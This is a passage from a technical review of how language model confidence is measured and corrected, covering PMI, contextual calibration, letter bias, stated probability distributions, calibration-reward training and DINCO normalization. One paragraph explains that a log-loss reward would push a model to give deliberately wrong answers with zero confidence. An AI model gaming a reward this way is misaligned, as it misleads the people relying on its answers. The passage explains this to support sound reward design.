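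The original formula then applies a softmax to the ratios pᵢ / bᵢ, while later work usually divides them by their sum. Both versions choose the same label, so they have the same accuracy, but they give different probabilities. Suppose the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.99 for a review and 0.618 for the input "N/A". The ratios are then 1.602 for "positive" and 0.026 for "negative". Dividing by their sum gives "positive" a probability of 0.98, while the softmax gives it 0.83. Despite the method's name, Zhao and colleagues say that their goal is not calibration in the statistical sense, so neither 0.98 nor 0.83 is guaranteed to be well calibrated.

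Contextual calibration can fail badly when labels have several tokens, because a long label has a tiny probability without the input and dividing by it produces a huge score. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense therefore take geometric means before dividing, which they call *normalized contextual calibration*:

score(y) = P(y | input)^(1/m) / P(y | empty input)^(1/m)

To show the problem, they asked Llama 3.1 8B to label a very positive review and added an absurd sixth label, the long opening sentence of *A Tale of Two Cities*. The table gives the probabilities for three of the labels.

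| Method | "positive" | "very positive" | Dickens quotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw probability | 0.86 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Length normalization | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Contextual calibration | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| Normalized contextual calibration | 0.14 | 0.81 | 0.04 |

The combined method did best across eight classification sets with five worked examples. The same model's average F1 score, a measure of accuracy that weights all labels equally, was 63.5 with the combined method, 54.7 with length normalization, 54.2 with raw probabilities and 15.4 with contextual calibration. The combined method also did best on three multiple-choice sets where the prompt did not show the options, with 51.9 against 43.9 for raw probabilities.

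### Base rates removed along with the bias

Bayes' rule shows what PMI leaves out:

P(answer | question) / P(answer) = P(question | answer) / P(question)

The last term is the same for every option, so the rescaled ratios are the probabilities of a reasoner who considered all the options equally likely before reading the question. Using these ratios removes the model's bias toward common words, but it also removes any information the model has about which answers are commonly true.

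Suppose a question describes a patient with a cough and asks for the cause. The model gives "a cold" a probability of 0.30 and "tuberculosis" 0.012. After a neutral prompt, it gives them 0.01 and 0.0002. Rescaling the first pair to sum to 1 gives tuberculosis 0.04. PMI first divides each answer's probability by its probability after the neutral prompt, which gives 30 for a cold and 60 for tuberculosis, and rescaling these gives tuberculosis 0.67. People write "a cold" more often partly because colds are more common, and the neutral prompt cannot separate this from other reasons the phrase is common. Wiegreffe and colleagues similarly note that PMI lowers the score of any answer that fits many questions.

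PMI is defensible for exam questions. Exam writers choose wrong options to be tempting, so how often an answer is true in general may be weak evidence of whether it is correct here. Contextual calibration is similarly defensible on test sets with equal numbers of each label. But if only 5% of messages are spam, contextual calibration makes the probabilities worse by forcing a blank message to have a 50% probability of being spam.

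The accuracy results suggest that division helps most when the model lacks information about the options. In the tests by Wiegreffe and colleagues, PMI always raised accuracy when the prompt omitted the options, but it generally lowered accuracy for the two strongest models, which did best when the prompt showed them. PMI also lowered the largest GPT-3's accuracy by ten points on the easy ARC questions, where Holtzman and colleagues found many stock phrases among the correct answers. Normalized contextual calibration likewise lowered F1 for Llama 3.1 8B on the two classification sets with the fewest labels, where the worked examples already included every label.

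### Letter and position bias

The base-rate objection is much weaker for answer letters, because an option's letter is normally unrelated to whether the option is true, although Correa-Guillén and colleagues note that exam writers slightly avoid putting the correct answer first or last. Letters still strongly affect which option a model chooses. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested 20 models in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*. On MMLU questions with the correct answers spread evenly across the letters, Llama 30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%. Its accuracy was 68.2% when the correct answer was always A and 41.2% when it was always D.

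A model might favour the letter A itself or whichever option comes first. To separate these biases, the researchers shuffled the letters in one test, so that the first option might be labelled C, and removed them in another. For GPT-3.5 on MMLU, the standard deviation of accuracy across the four letters was 5.5 points normally, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 with no letters. The letters were therefore the main cause of the bias in that model, but several other models still had a strong position bias. Removing the letters usually lowered accuracy, so it is not a practical fix.

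The standard remedy is to ask the question with the options in several orders and average each option's probability, whatever its letter:

P(option) = (1/K) Σ P(letter of the option in order k | question, order k)

Using all orders of four options takes 24 runs. Rotating the list takes only four and still puts each option under each letter once. Zheng and colleagues also developed a cheaper method, PriDe, which assumes that

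observed probability ∝ letter preference × belief in the option

The evaluator rotates the options on a small sample of questions, perhaps 5%. For each letter, they average the log-probabilities over the rotations, then apply a softmax across the letters. Each option appears once under each letter, so the options' contributions cancel, leaving only the letter preference. The evaluator averages these preferences over the sample, divides the letter probabilities on all other questions by the averages, and rescales the results to sum to 1. If the average preferences are 0.40, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15, the earlier probabilities of 0.70, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05 become 0.55, 0.19, 0.16 and 0.10.

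Zheng and colleagues describe the result as the model's "true belief" about the options. If their assumption holds, arithmetic averaging does not recover that belief. Suppose the belief is 0.80 for option X and 0.20 for option Y, and the model prefers the letter A to B by 0.70 to 0.30. The model then gives X a probability of 0.903 when X is labelled A and 0.632 when X is labelled B. The average, 0.77, is too low. Taking each option's geometric mean over the two orders and then rescaling gives exactly 0.80 for X. This may partly explain why Zheng and colleagues found that averaging flattened the distributions considerably. An evaluator who sees better calibration after averaging should therefore check whether the flattening alone explains it.

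The assumption of a fixed letter preference is doubtful. Averaging over answer orders reversed some of the model's high-confidence choices, whereas PriDe mostly changed uncertain ones. A modest, fixed preference for each letter would not produce those high-confidence reversals.

Letter bias may also affect the first token more than the model's written answer. In *Look at the Text*, written answers showed less selection bias than first-token answers in every model except Mistral 7B. For Gemma 7B, whose first token and written answer disagreed 56.8% of the time, the written answers were also more accurate than first-token answers corrected with PriDe. Evaluators who can collect full replies may not need the correction, but they lose the probabilities that a single run provides.

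### Corrections with evidence on calibration

The studies that introduced PMI, contextual calibration and PriDe evaluated them mainly by accuracy or by how evenly models handled the answer letters, neither of which measures calibration. Three recent studies measured calibration directly.

*Mind the Gap* (2025) compares two ways to tokenize the space before an answer letter, a choice many evaluators make without noticing. If the prompt ends with "Answer:", the next token is the space and letter together, which is how models' tokenizers normally split such text. If the prompt ends with "Answer: ", the next token is the letter alone. On MMLU, joining the space to the letter raised accuracy in all 15 models tested, by up to 2.5 points, and moved Qwen 2.5 72B ahead of Llama 3.1 70B Instruct into first place. On HellaSwag, it raised Qwen's accuracy by more than 11 points.

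The joined form also lowered the expected calibration error on MMLU in 12 of the 15 models. The error fell from 2.58% to 0.50% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 7.40% to 1.74% for Gemma 3 4B, but rose from 3.91% to 4.87% for Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. It stayed at about 20% for the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 4B, so the joined form does not fix the overconfidence that comes with post-training. It is still the easiest correction to recommend, because it takes no extra work and does not divide out any of the model's knowledge.

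For normalized contextual calibration, the evidence comes from Llama 3.1 8B on the eight classification sets:

| Method | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|
| Raw probability | 0.270 |
| Length normalization | 0.135 |
| Contextual calibration | 0.635 |
| Normalized contextual calibration | 0.133 |

Length normalization alone accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Dividing by the scores for an empty input raised F1 but hardly changed the calibration error. Length normalization acts partly as a temperature above one, so some of the improvement may come from making an overconfident model less confident overall.

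The correction for synonyms produced the largest improvement. Badhe and colleagues tested it on two small models, Qwen3 1.7B and Phi-4-mini, using Reddit comments labelled using a set of 28 emotions and online comments that people had rated for toxicity. For Qwen on the emotion labels, the expected calibration error fell from 0.574 to 0.069 and the Brier score from 0.842 to 0.591. On the toxicity ratings, the calibration error fell from 0.482 to 0.108, but the Brier score fell only from 0.571 to 0.517.

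These models were often wrong, with F1 scores of about 0.25 on the emotions, so almost any method that lowered their confidence would have reduced the calibration error. The researchers did not compare their method with a single temperature fitted to known outcomes, which would have shown how much of the gain came from the synonyms. But the method also improved how well the models separated right labels from wrong ones, which suggests that the synonyms carried some information. Unlike PMI, the method adds probability that the model gave to an answer, so it does not have to discard base rates.

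## Asking the model to state a distribution

The corrections for wording, length and letters all start from the probability the model assigns to a piece of text. An evaluator can instead ask the model to state a probability for every option in one reply.

### The case for asking

When a model writes 0.70 next to option A, the number is its stated probability that A is correct. This number should not depend on how common A's wording is, how many tokens A has, or how likely the model is to open its reply with a word like "Certainly". The method also needs no logits, which companies often don't provide for their strongest models.

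A model can also state a distribution after written reasoning. The probability of the chosen letter is often close to one after a chain of reasoning, but a model that has concluded A can still state a probability of 0.60 for it. That number may depend on the particular chain. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes confidence stated before reasoning, which estimates the chance that the model will solve the question, from confidence stated afterwards, which estimates the chance that a specific answer is right. If most of a model's chains would lead to A but this one led to B, the model will favour A only if it accounts for the other chains it could have written.

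Another argument is that stating a distribution makes the model weigh the options against each other. *Don't Miss the Forest for the Trees* (Wang, Ma and Liu, 2025) gives the example of a nine-option question about advertising rules. Asked for an answer and one confidence, the model stated 0.98. Asked for its two best guesses, it gave them 0.95 and 0.35, which sum to 1.30. Asked for a distribution, it gave the top option only 0.60, but its nine numbers summed to 1.15. It then cut the five least likely options from 0.05 to 0.02 each, which brought the total to 1. The model therefore did its own conversion and left the top option at 0.60, whereas proportional scaling would have lowered it to 0.52.

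### A typical prompt and reply

For multiple-choice questions, Michael and colleagues instructed each model to:

1. reason about the question in at most 100 words;
2. name the best answer by its letter;
3. give every option a number from 0.0 to 1.0 for the likelihood that it is correct, with the numbers summing to 1;
4. return all this in a fixed format with one field per option.

When the stated numbers did not sum to one, the researchers used proportional rescaling, which divides each number by the total.

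Suppose the model that gave A to D separate confidences of 0.90, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 is now given all four options together and outputs 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. These sum to 1.05, and dividing each by the sum gives 0.667, 0.190, 0.095 and 0.048. The choice of conversion hardly matters here because the excess over 1 is only 0.05, compared with 0.40 for the separate confidences.

The division fails when a model gives every option zero, and the researchers dropped the few replies that did so. It also assumes that the options cover every possible answer. For open-ended questions, Wang and colleagues ask the model for a few candidate answers plus "None of the above", to account for the probability of answers the model has not listed.

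### Eleven models on six question sets

Michael and colleagues preregistered their analyses. They tested five reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, and six chat models, including GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1. They asked for a full distribution on only three of the six question sets. The table averages the results over the eleven models.

| Question set | What the model rated | Mean confidence | Mean accuracy |
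|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science trivia) | every option | 91% | 96% |
| SAT-EN (reading passages) | every option | 82% | 94% |
| LSAT-AR (logic puzzles) | every option | 84% | 59% |
| BoolQ (true or false) | its own answer | 92% | 82% |
| HaluEval (true and false answers) | a supplied answer | 69% | 52% |
| LifeEval (age at death) | its own answer | 61% | 53% |

Overall, mean confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%. The gap depends on the mix of questions, and weighting the six sets equally gives a mean confidence of 80% and an accuracy of 73%. The models were overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. On the logic puzzles, seven models were right 29% to 45% of the time and stated mean confidences of 64% to 90%, while o3 was right 97% of the time and stated a mean confidence of only 82%.

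Psychologists have long found this hard-easy effect in people. Michael and colleagues explain it partly as a statistical effect, in which confidence that follows accuracy only loosely is too high where accuracy is low and too low where it is high. This limits what any uniform correction can do, since lowering every confidence would improve the results on the logic puzzles but worsen those on the reading passages.

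The logic results cover only the 86 of the original 230 questions that every model answered in a usable form, so the sample is small and may be unrepresentative.

### LifeEval

The researchers built LifeEval to vary difficulty while keeping the task the same. The model learns an American's sex and that the person has reached a certain age. It predicts the age at death and states its confidence that the prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. This is a single confidence, not a distribution, but official life tables supply the correct confidence for every question. For a guess of k and a margin of r years, it is

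p = Σ Sᵢ · qᵢ, summed over ages i from k − r to k + r

where Sᵢ is the chance that the person lives to age i and qᵢ is the chance of then dying at that age.

| | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Mean stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| Mean true probability | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation of stated with true probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |
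| Confidences that were multiples of 5% | 61.1% | 91.4% |

The hard-easy effect appeared here too. With a margin of one year, the models' average stated probability was 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, the average stated probability was 80.5%, while the true probability was 92.0%. The effect was much weaker in the reasoning models.

Memorization may explain part of the reasoning models' success. An automated check found clear use of specific life-table values in about 71% of replies from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in 50% from o3. It found almost no such use in replies from Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4, yet their calibration errors (0.040 and 0.063) were lower than any chat model's. Both models also rounded at least 90% of their confidences to a multiple of 5%, so rounded numbers can be well calibrated.

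### One confidence or a whole distribution

Michael and colleagues did not ask for both a single confidence and a distribution on the same questions, so their study cannot show whether rating every option helps. Wang and colleagues did make this comparison. Their results for two models, as expected calibration errors, run from the easiest question set to the hardest:

| Model and method | MedQA | MMLU-Pro | MedXpertQA |
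|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, one confidence | 0.053 | 0.172 | 0.564 |
| GPT-4.1, two guesses | 0.041 | 0.092 | 0.402 |
| GPT-4.1, distribution | 0.073 | 0.045 | 0.290 |
| Qwen3 30B, token probability | 0.121 | 0.190 | 0.732 |
| Qwen3 30B, one confidence | 0.088 | 0.162 | 0.689 |
| Qwen3 30B, two guesses | 0.072 | 0.152 | 0.683 |
| Qwen3 30B, distribution | 0.096 | 0.059 | 0.359 |

Asking for a distribution greatly reduced the error on the two harder sets and slightly increased it on the easy one, where GPT-4.1 was right 94% of the time. Any method that lowers confidence would tend to produce this pattern. *AUROC* helps show whether the distribution also added information. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means that confidence doesn't help tell them apart. For GPT-4.1 on MMLU-Pro, AUROC rose from 0.715 with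 a single confidence to 0.812 with a distribution. Lowering every confidence by the same amount would not have changed AUROC, so the distribution also made confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

A longer prompt that told models to consider alternatives and list their uncertainties, but asked for only one confidence, did not produce the same gains. The gains therefore seem to come from requiring the model to cover all the answers. In a small Qwen3 model, stating a distribution took about 50% more tokens than stating a single confidence.

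The advantage disappears when a model cannot easily generate alternative answers. On olympiad math problems without listed options, asking the small Qwen3 model for a distribution lowered its accuracy from 73.4% to 67.0% and raised its calibration error from 0.239 to 0.305.

These figures also cover only the option the model rated most likely. The small Qwen3 model's whole distribution on MedXpertQA had a Brier score of 1.190. A uniform distribution over K options scores 1 − 1/K, which is below 1, so the model would have done better by giving every option the same probability.

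### Stated confidence, token probabilities and answer frequency

Tian and colleagues made the influential early case for stated confidence in 2023. According to Kim and Kang, Tian's team asked models for a best guess and the probability that it was correct, and found the stated probabilities better calibrated than those estimated by sampling. Later studies disagreed, with some favouring token probabilities and others agreement among sampled answers.

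Kim and Kang varied only the text before a fixed answer and found that this could change whether stated confidence or token probability performed better. Stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.702. Token probability scored 0.568 after the bare question and 0.757 after the prompt that had produced the answer. In 8 of 20 settings, switching between these two contexts changed which score was better calibrated. The context mattered much less when the model saw a list of options and replied with a letter, and in that format the same score always had the higher AUROC.

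Whether the model reasons first may explain much of the remaining disagreement. Without reasoning, letter probabilities usually separate right from wrong answers better than stated confidence does. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested GPT-4o, two Gemma models and a Qwen3 model on two multiple-choice sets. AUROC ranged from 0.62 to 0.80 for letter probabilities and from 0.51 to 0.68 for a stated percentage. After reasoning, stated confidence tends to do better. Michael and colleagues compared the two methods on GPT-4o and two Llama models and found that stated confidence was usually slightly better calibrated, but they warn that the reasoning had often already named the answer, which inflated the answer's token probability. The token probabilities in Wang and colleagues' table also come after the reasoning.

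Two broader comparisons went against stated confidence:

- Xia, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2025), in *Influences on LLM Calibration*, compared several methods on 12 open models and counted how often each came first. Raw token probability won 107 times and stated confidence 9 times. Only one of the four prompt styles asked for a confidence, but even four times as many wins would have left it far behind.
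- *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) tested seven models on a version of MMLU in African languages. The calibration error was 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token probability. In English the two were about equal.

Answer frequency is harder to rank against stated confidence. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 mini answered 50 difficult science questions. Agreement among its samples correlated with correctness at 0.31, compared with 0.21 for stated confidence, but stated confidence was better for choosing which questions to leave unanswered. With so few questions, none of these differences was reliable. In the larger comparison described earlier, agreement did better but required much more computation.

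An evaluator who can sample repeatedly can combine sampling with stated confidence. Wang and colleagues sampled up to 16 replies per question, added up the confidence stated for each answer across the replies, and divided each sum by the total. When each reply gave a confidence for only one answer, this was about as good as counting answers. When each reply gave a distribution over the answers, it produced a lower Brier score and needed fewer samples.

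Almost all these comparisons used a single stated confidence, so they provide little evidence about how a full stated distribution compares with letter probabilities read before any reasoning.

### Round numbers, saturation and unstable replies

The most visible objection is that models use very few numbers. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models for a confidence from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its replies. GPT-5.2 gave 95 on 42% of questions and was right on 85% of those, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those.

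Rounding and saturation cause different kinds of error. Rounding to the nearest 0.05 moves a probability by at most 0.025, which adds at most 0.0006 to the expected Brier score on that answer. Rounding down to zero is a bigger problem under log loss. As with missing letters, anyone using log loss needs to replace zeros with a small positive number and report its value.

Saturation is more serious, because if a model says 100 for most of its answers, no conversion based on that number alone can separate the right ones from the wrong ones. Changing the scale helps a little. All the models that Dai and Wang tested separated right from wrong answers better on a scale from 0 to 20, where each step equals five points on the 0-to-100 scale, matching models' tendency to round to multiples of five. Raising the bottom of the scale to 60 did not help, because the models still gave scores near the top.

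An evaluator with access to logits can also recover some of the lost detail. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes reading the probability P(d) of each possible first decimal digit d and averaging over the digits:

confidence = Σ P(d) · (d/10 + 0.05)

If the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to the digit 9, 0.3 to 8 and 0.1 to 5, the confidence is 0.88, although the most likely reply begins with 0.9.

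Saturation also varies between models and tests. *ConfidenceBench* told models that 25 stands for a random guess among four options. Claude Opus 4.6 used the full range of confidences and was right more often when it stated higher ones. It tied for the best Brier score, 0.103, with a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model that often stated 100 in Dai and Wang's tests. A human volunteer scored 0.105. But 5 of the 15 models scored worse than a random guesser who always states 25%.

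Stated numbers can also change when nothing relevant has changed. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) had Claude rate the same answers repeatedly. The ratings had a typical standard deviation of 0.02 on MMLU-Pro and 0.13 on GPQA, a harder set of science questions. An answer's wording can also affect its rating, despite the argument that stated confidence is about the proposition. When Kim and Kang supplied two correct names for the same answer, the standard name received 0.114 more confidence on average than an alternative. Averaging over repeated requests reduces the random variation but not the effect of wording.

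The probabilities a model states can carry information even if, as some critics think, they imitate how people talk. The Claude Sonnet models' replies on LifeEval, for example, are heavily rounded but well calibrated. There are signs of imitation. People also round to multiples of five, and *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) finds that models put words for probability in much the same order as people do, though the models are not well calibrated.

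In Kumaran's experiment, a model answered a question and stated its confidence, then decided in a separate step whether to give the answer to a user or say "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted that decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by up to 0.26 in AUROC. Letter probabilities showed little or no such difference in most cases. This suggests that stated confidence partly measures how likely the model is to give an answer rather than abstain. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the pattern in models' internal activations that tracked accuracy was almost unrelated to the pattern that tracked stated confidence. Adjusting the activations to align stated confidence with the accuracy signal greatly reduced calibration error, so the activations contained better information about accuracy than the models' stated confidence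 did.

### Training models to state calibrated confidence

The main reply to these objections is that developers can train models to do better. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022) was an early attempt, which trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in answers to arithmetic questions. A more recent method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), rewards each reply with

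reward = y − (r − y)²

where r is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The subtracted term is the Brier score on that answer, so if the answer has a probability p of being right, the best report is r = p, which gives an expected reward of p². Because p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving its most probable answer.

Some proper scores lack this second property. If log loss replaced the squared error, an answer with a 20% chance of being right would score 0.20 − 0.50 = −0.30 on average. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero would score 0, so the model would learn to give wrong answers to hard questions.

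Wang and colleagues used RLCR to train a small Qwen3 model on medical questions. On MMLU-Pro, which covers many other subjects, training reduced the model's calibration error from 0.243 to 0.174 when it stated a single confidence, and from 0.091 to 0.052 when it stated a distribution. Asking for a distribution without training therefore reduced the error more than training the model to state a single confidence. On the very hard MedXpertQA, the error with a distribution fell only slightly, from 0.472 to 0.451.

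Other kinds of training have had mixed results. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports a preregistered attempt to teach Gemma 3 4B to state confidences that matched the agreement among its samples. The original method failed, and the training worked only after later changes. A reward based on whether answers are correct trains a model to state calibrated confidences, which makes its reports more faithful to its credences only if those credences are well calibrated.

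Training may also fail to stop a model from making its confidences sum to one when they should not. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3 model to list three answers with a confidence for each, then tested it on questions with some of the necessary information removed. The right answer was among the three less than 30% of the time, so the confidences should usually have summed to much less than one. They still summed to one, although the reward penalized this. The model's calibration error on the first answer was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for a model trained to give one answer and one confidence. A stated total of one is therefore poor evidence that the model assigns little probability to answers outside the list.

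## Removing the excess from separately stated confidences

When a model writes all its probabilities in one reply, it can make them sum to one by arithmetic alone. Wang and Stengel-Eskin therefore ask about each candidate answer in a separate query, so that the model cannot adjust one confidence to fit the others. The evaluator can then use the total to measure how much the confidences conflict, but has to decide how to resolve it.

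The scores of 0.90, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 for options A to D could be percentages the model wrote or could come from the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" when the model judges each option. Researchers call the yes-or-no version P(True).

### Why the scores sum to more than one

Wang and Stengel-Eskin attribute the excess confidence to *suggestibility*, meaning that when a model has little knowledge about a claim, including the claim in the prompt raises the model's confidence in it. They tested this on 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, using Qwen3 8B and ten candidate answers per question. If the model's confidence reflected its lack of knowledge, its total confidence across the candidates should have been lower on questions it got wrong. If its errors came from false beliefs, the totals should have been similar for questions it got right and wrong. The mean and median totals were higher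 on the questions it got wrong, although many of those totals were near zero. This result fits the suggestibility hypothesis, but correctness is only a rough measure of a model's knowledge.

This behaviour could be rational, since the fact that someone proposed an answer may be some evidence for it. Each of the four scores then depends on different information, because each query mentions a different option, so the scores need not sum to one.

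A second explanation, which Wang and Stengel-Eskin take from Zhu and Griffiths (2024), is that the model starts every judgment from the same prior. Suppose each score is a weighted average of the model's credence (60%) and a default of one half (40%). The scores for four options then add up to 0.6 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.40, as in the example, while the scores for two options still add up to one. But no score could be below 0.20, so this explanation does not fit options C and D.

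Psychologists have found a similar pattern in people. Support theory predicts that people's probability judgments of a hypothesis and its negation sum to about one, while their separate judgments of three or more exhaustive hypotheses sum to more than one. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested this on Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, using 160 items with three possible labels each. On average, Jev's scores for the three labels summed to 1.14, while its scores for "the label is X" and "the label is not X" summed to 1.05.

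Every query defined all three labels and said that exactly one applied, so the excess was not caused by leaving the other labels out of the prompt. Random variation was also too small to explain the results, because Jev's totals on the negation pairs departed from one by about five times as much as its variation between repeated calls would produce. The departures were concentrated where Jev was uncertain, as expected if Jev were suggestible. Support theory also predicts that an event will seem more probable when it is described as a list of its parts, but Jev did not show this effect.

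### DINCO: dividing by the total

Wang and Stengel-Eskin call their method DINCO, short for Distractor-Normalized Coherence, where a distractor is a rival answer. It assumes that suggestibility multiplies the credence in every rival claim by the same factor:

score = β × credence

If the assumption holds, the scores sum to β because the credences sum to one, so dividing each score by the total recovers the credences. In the example, β is 1.40 and the results are 0.643, 0.214, 0.107 and 0.036. The method divides by max(1, total), which leaves the scores unchanged when the total is below one.

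The reason for the assumption is that rival answers to a question depend on the same small body of knowledge, so a model that lacks knowledge about one should lack it about equally for the others. The TriviaQA test supports the idea that missing knowledge inflates the total, but it does not show that the inflation is equal across a question's answers.

For questions without listed options, the model first has to generate the rivals, and some of them may overlap. A separate small language model estimates whether each claim entails or contradicts another, and DINCO uses these estimates to compute two weights:

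- The *uniqueness weight* is one divided by the sum of the probabilities that the claims in the set, including the claim itself, entail it. Two equivalent claims get a weight of one half each.
- The *contradiction weight* is the average probability that the rival and the main answer contradict each other, taken in both directions. A rewording of the main answer gets a weight near zero.

The total is the main answer's score plus each rival's score multiplied by both its weights. Suppose the main answer is "1980", with a score of 0.60, and the rivals are "1990" at 0.60, "in 1990" at 0.60 and "1995" at 0.30. Dividing by the unweighted total of 2.10 would reduce the main answer's score to 0.29. If "1990" and "in 1990" each get half weight because they are duplicates, the total is 1.50 and the main answer gets 0.40. For Qwen3 8B on TriviaQA, dividing by the weighted total gave a calibration error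 of 0.171. Dividing without the weights gave 0.358, which was worse than not dividing at all.

DINCO's last step averages the divided score with answer frequency. If A has a divided score of 0.643 and makes up 80% of sampled answers, its final confidence is 0.72. DINCO combines the two measures because they often disagree. The answer that Qwen3 8B was most likely to generate also had the highest P(True) on only 592 of the 1,000 trivia questions.

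The table gives expected calibration errors on TriviaQA and on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be hard for leading models.

| Model and question set | P(True) | P(True) divided by total | Answer frequency | DINCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, TriviaQA | 0.240 | 0.171 | 0.236 | 0.097 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, TriviaQA | 0.387 | 0.084 | 0.233 | 0.177 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, TriviaQA | 0.189 | 0.168 | 0.065 | 0.044 |
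| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 0.300 | 0.218 | 0.303 | 0.121 |
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 0.547 | 0.164 | 0.220 | 0.089 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, SimpleQA | 0.409 | 0.105 | 0.170 | 0.088 |

Division reduced the error in every row. It also raised AUROC in all six cases, for example from 0.817 to 0.853 for Qwen3 8B and from 0.644 to 0.729 for GPT-4.1. The rivals' scores must therefore contain useful information, and they help most where P(True) is saturated, because two answers with a P(True) of 1 can have rivals with very different scores.

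Wang and Stengel-Eskin also compared separate queries with a single reply that listed ten guesses and their probabilities. With separately stated percentages, divided by their total, the calibration error on SimpleQA was 0.213 for GPT-4.1 and 0.208 for Gemini. With the single reply, it was 0.338 for GPT-4.1 and 0.535 for Gemini. AUROC improved for Gemini but fell slightly for GPT-4.1.

These results support taking the rivals' scores into account, but they don't show that division is the best way to do it. The baselines included no other formula for removing the excess, and a different one could perform better with the same scores.

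Equal inflation also cannot hold for every set of credences. No score can exceed one, so if β is 1.40, no credence can exceed 1/1.40, or 0.714. A model that gave A a score of 1.00 and the others a total of 0.40 would be assigned a credence of 0.714 for A, however certain it was. On four-option questions, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured average totals as high as 243% for answers supplied by the user, which would limit every option to 0.41. The assumption is more plausible for an obscure birth year, where every candidate has a low credence that can be multiplied by β without exceeding one.

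### Formulas from betting odds

Bookmakers' odds also imply probabilities that sum to more than 1. Koning and Zijm (2022), in *Betting market efficiency and prediction in binary choice models*, give the example of a match with odds of 5 on a home win and 1.16 on an away win, where the odds are the total payout per unit staked. If these odds were fair, the probabilities would be 1/5 = 0.20 and 1/1.16 = 0.86. These sum to 1.06, and the excess of 0.06 contains the bookmaker's margin.

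Statisticians and bettors have devised several ways to remove the excess. In the formulas below, q is a score, p the resulting probability, S the total of the scores and n the number of options. The constants t, k, c and z take whatever value makes the probabilities sum to one.

| Rule | Formula | Assumed source of the excess |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | p = q / S | The same factor multiplies every probability |
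| Equal subtraction | p = q − (S − 1) / n | Every option receives the same addition |
| Equal standard errors | p = q − t√(1 − q) | Every option receives the same number of standard errors |
| Power | p = qᵏ | Every probability is raised to the same power, 1/k |
| Odds ratio | p / (1 − p) = (1/c) · q / (1 − q) | The same factor multiplies the odds of every option |
| Shin | p = [√(z² + 4(1 − z)q²/S) − z] / (2(1 − z)) | The bookmaker guards against bettors who know the winner |

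Here are the results for the four scores in the example:

| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Proportional | 0.643 | 0.214 | 0.107 | 0.036 |
| Shin (z ≈ 0.188) | 0.736 | 0.188 | 0.066 | 0.009 |
| Odds ratio (c ≈ 2.605) | 0.776 | 0.141 | 0.063 | 0.020 |
| Power (k ≈ 1.733) | 0.833 | 0.124 | 0.037 | 0.006 |
| Equal subtraction | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.050 | −0.050 |
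| Equal standard errors | 0.859 | 0.190 | 0.029 | −0.078 |

Every rule keeps the options in the same order, but the rules give very different probabilities. Option A is three times as probable as B under the proportional rule and almost seven times as probable under the power rule. Option D has a probability of 0.036 under the proportional rule and 0.006 under the power rule.

**Equal subtraction** takes 0.10 from each option, which lowers option D from 0.05 to −0.05. A credence cannot be negative, so the assumption that the model added 0.10 to its credence in each option is false for these scores.

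**Power.** The evaluator finds the exponent k by trial. The four scores raised to the power k sum to 1.087 at k = 1.5, 0.925 at k = 2, and one at k = 1.733. Since 1/1.733 is 0.577, each score is the credence raised to the power 0.577. This equals a weighted geometric mean of the credence and 1, with a weight of 0.577 on the credence. On this reading, the model moves part of the way towards accepting whatever claim it is shown. An evaluator who knows the outcomes of past questions can instead fit k to them.

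**Odds ratio.** This rule subtracts the same amount from the log-odds of every option, here ln 2.605 = 0.96, which divides the odds by 2.605. By Bayes' rule, evidence multiplies the odds of a claim by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The odds-ratio rule therefore exactly reverses the inflation in the scores if the model treats the mention of an option as evidence for it, with the same likelihood ratio for every option. In the example, the model would be treating each option as 2.6 times as likely to be mentioned if it is true as if it is false.

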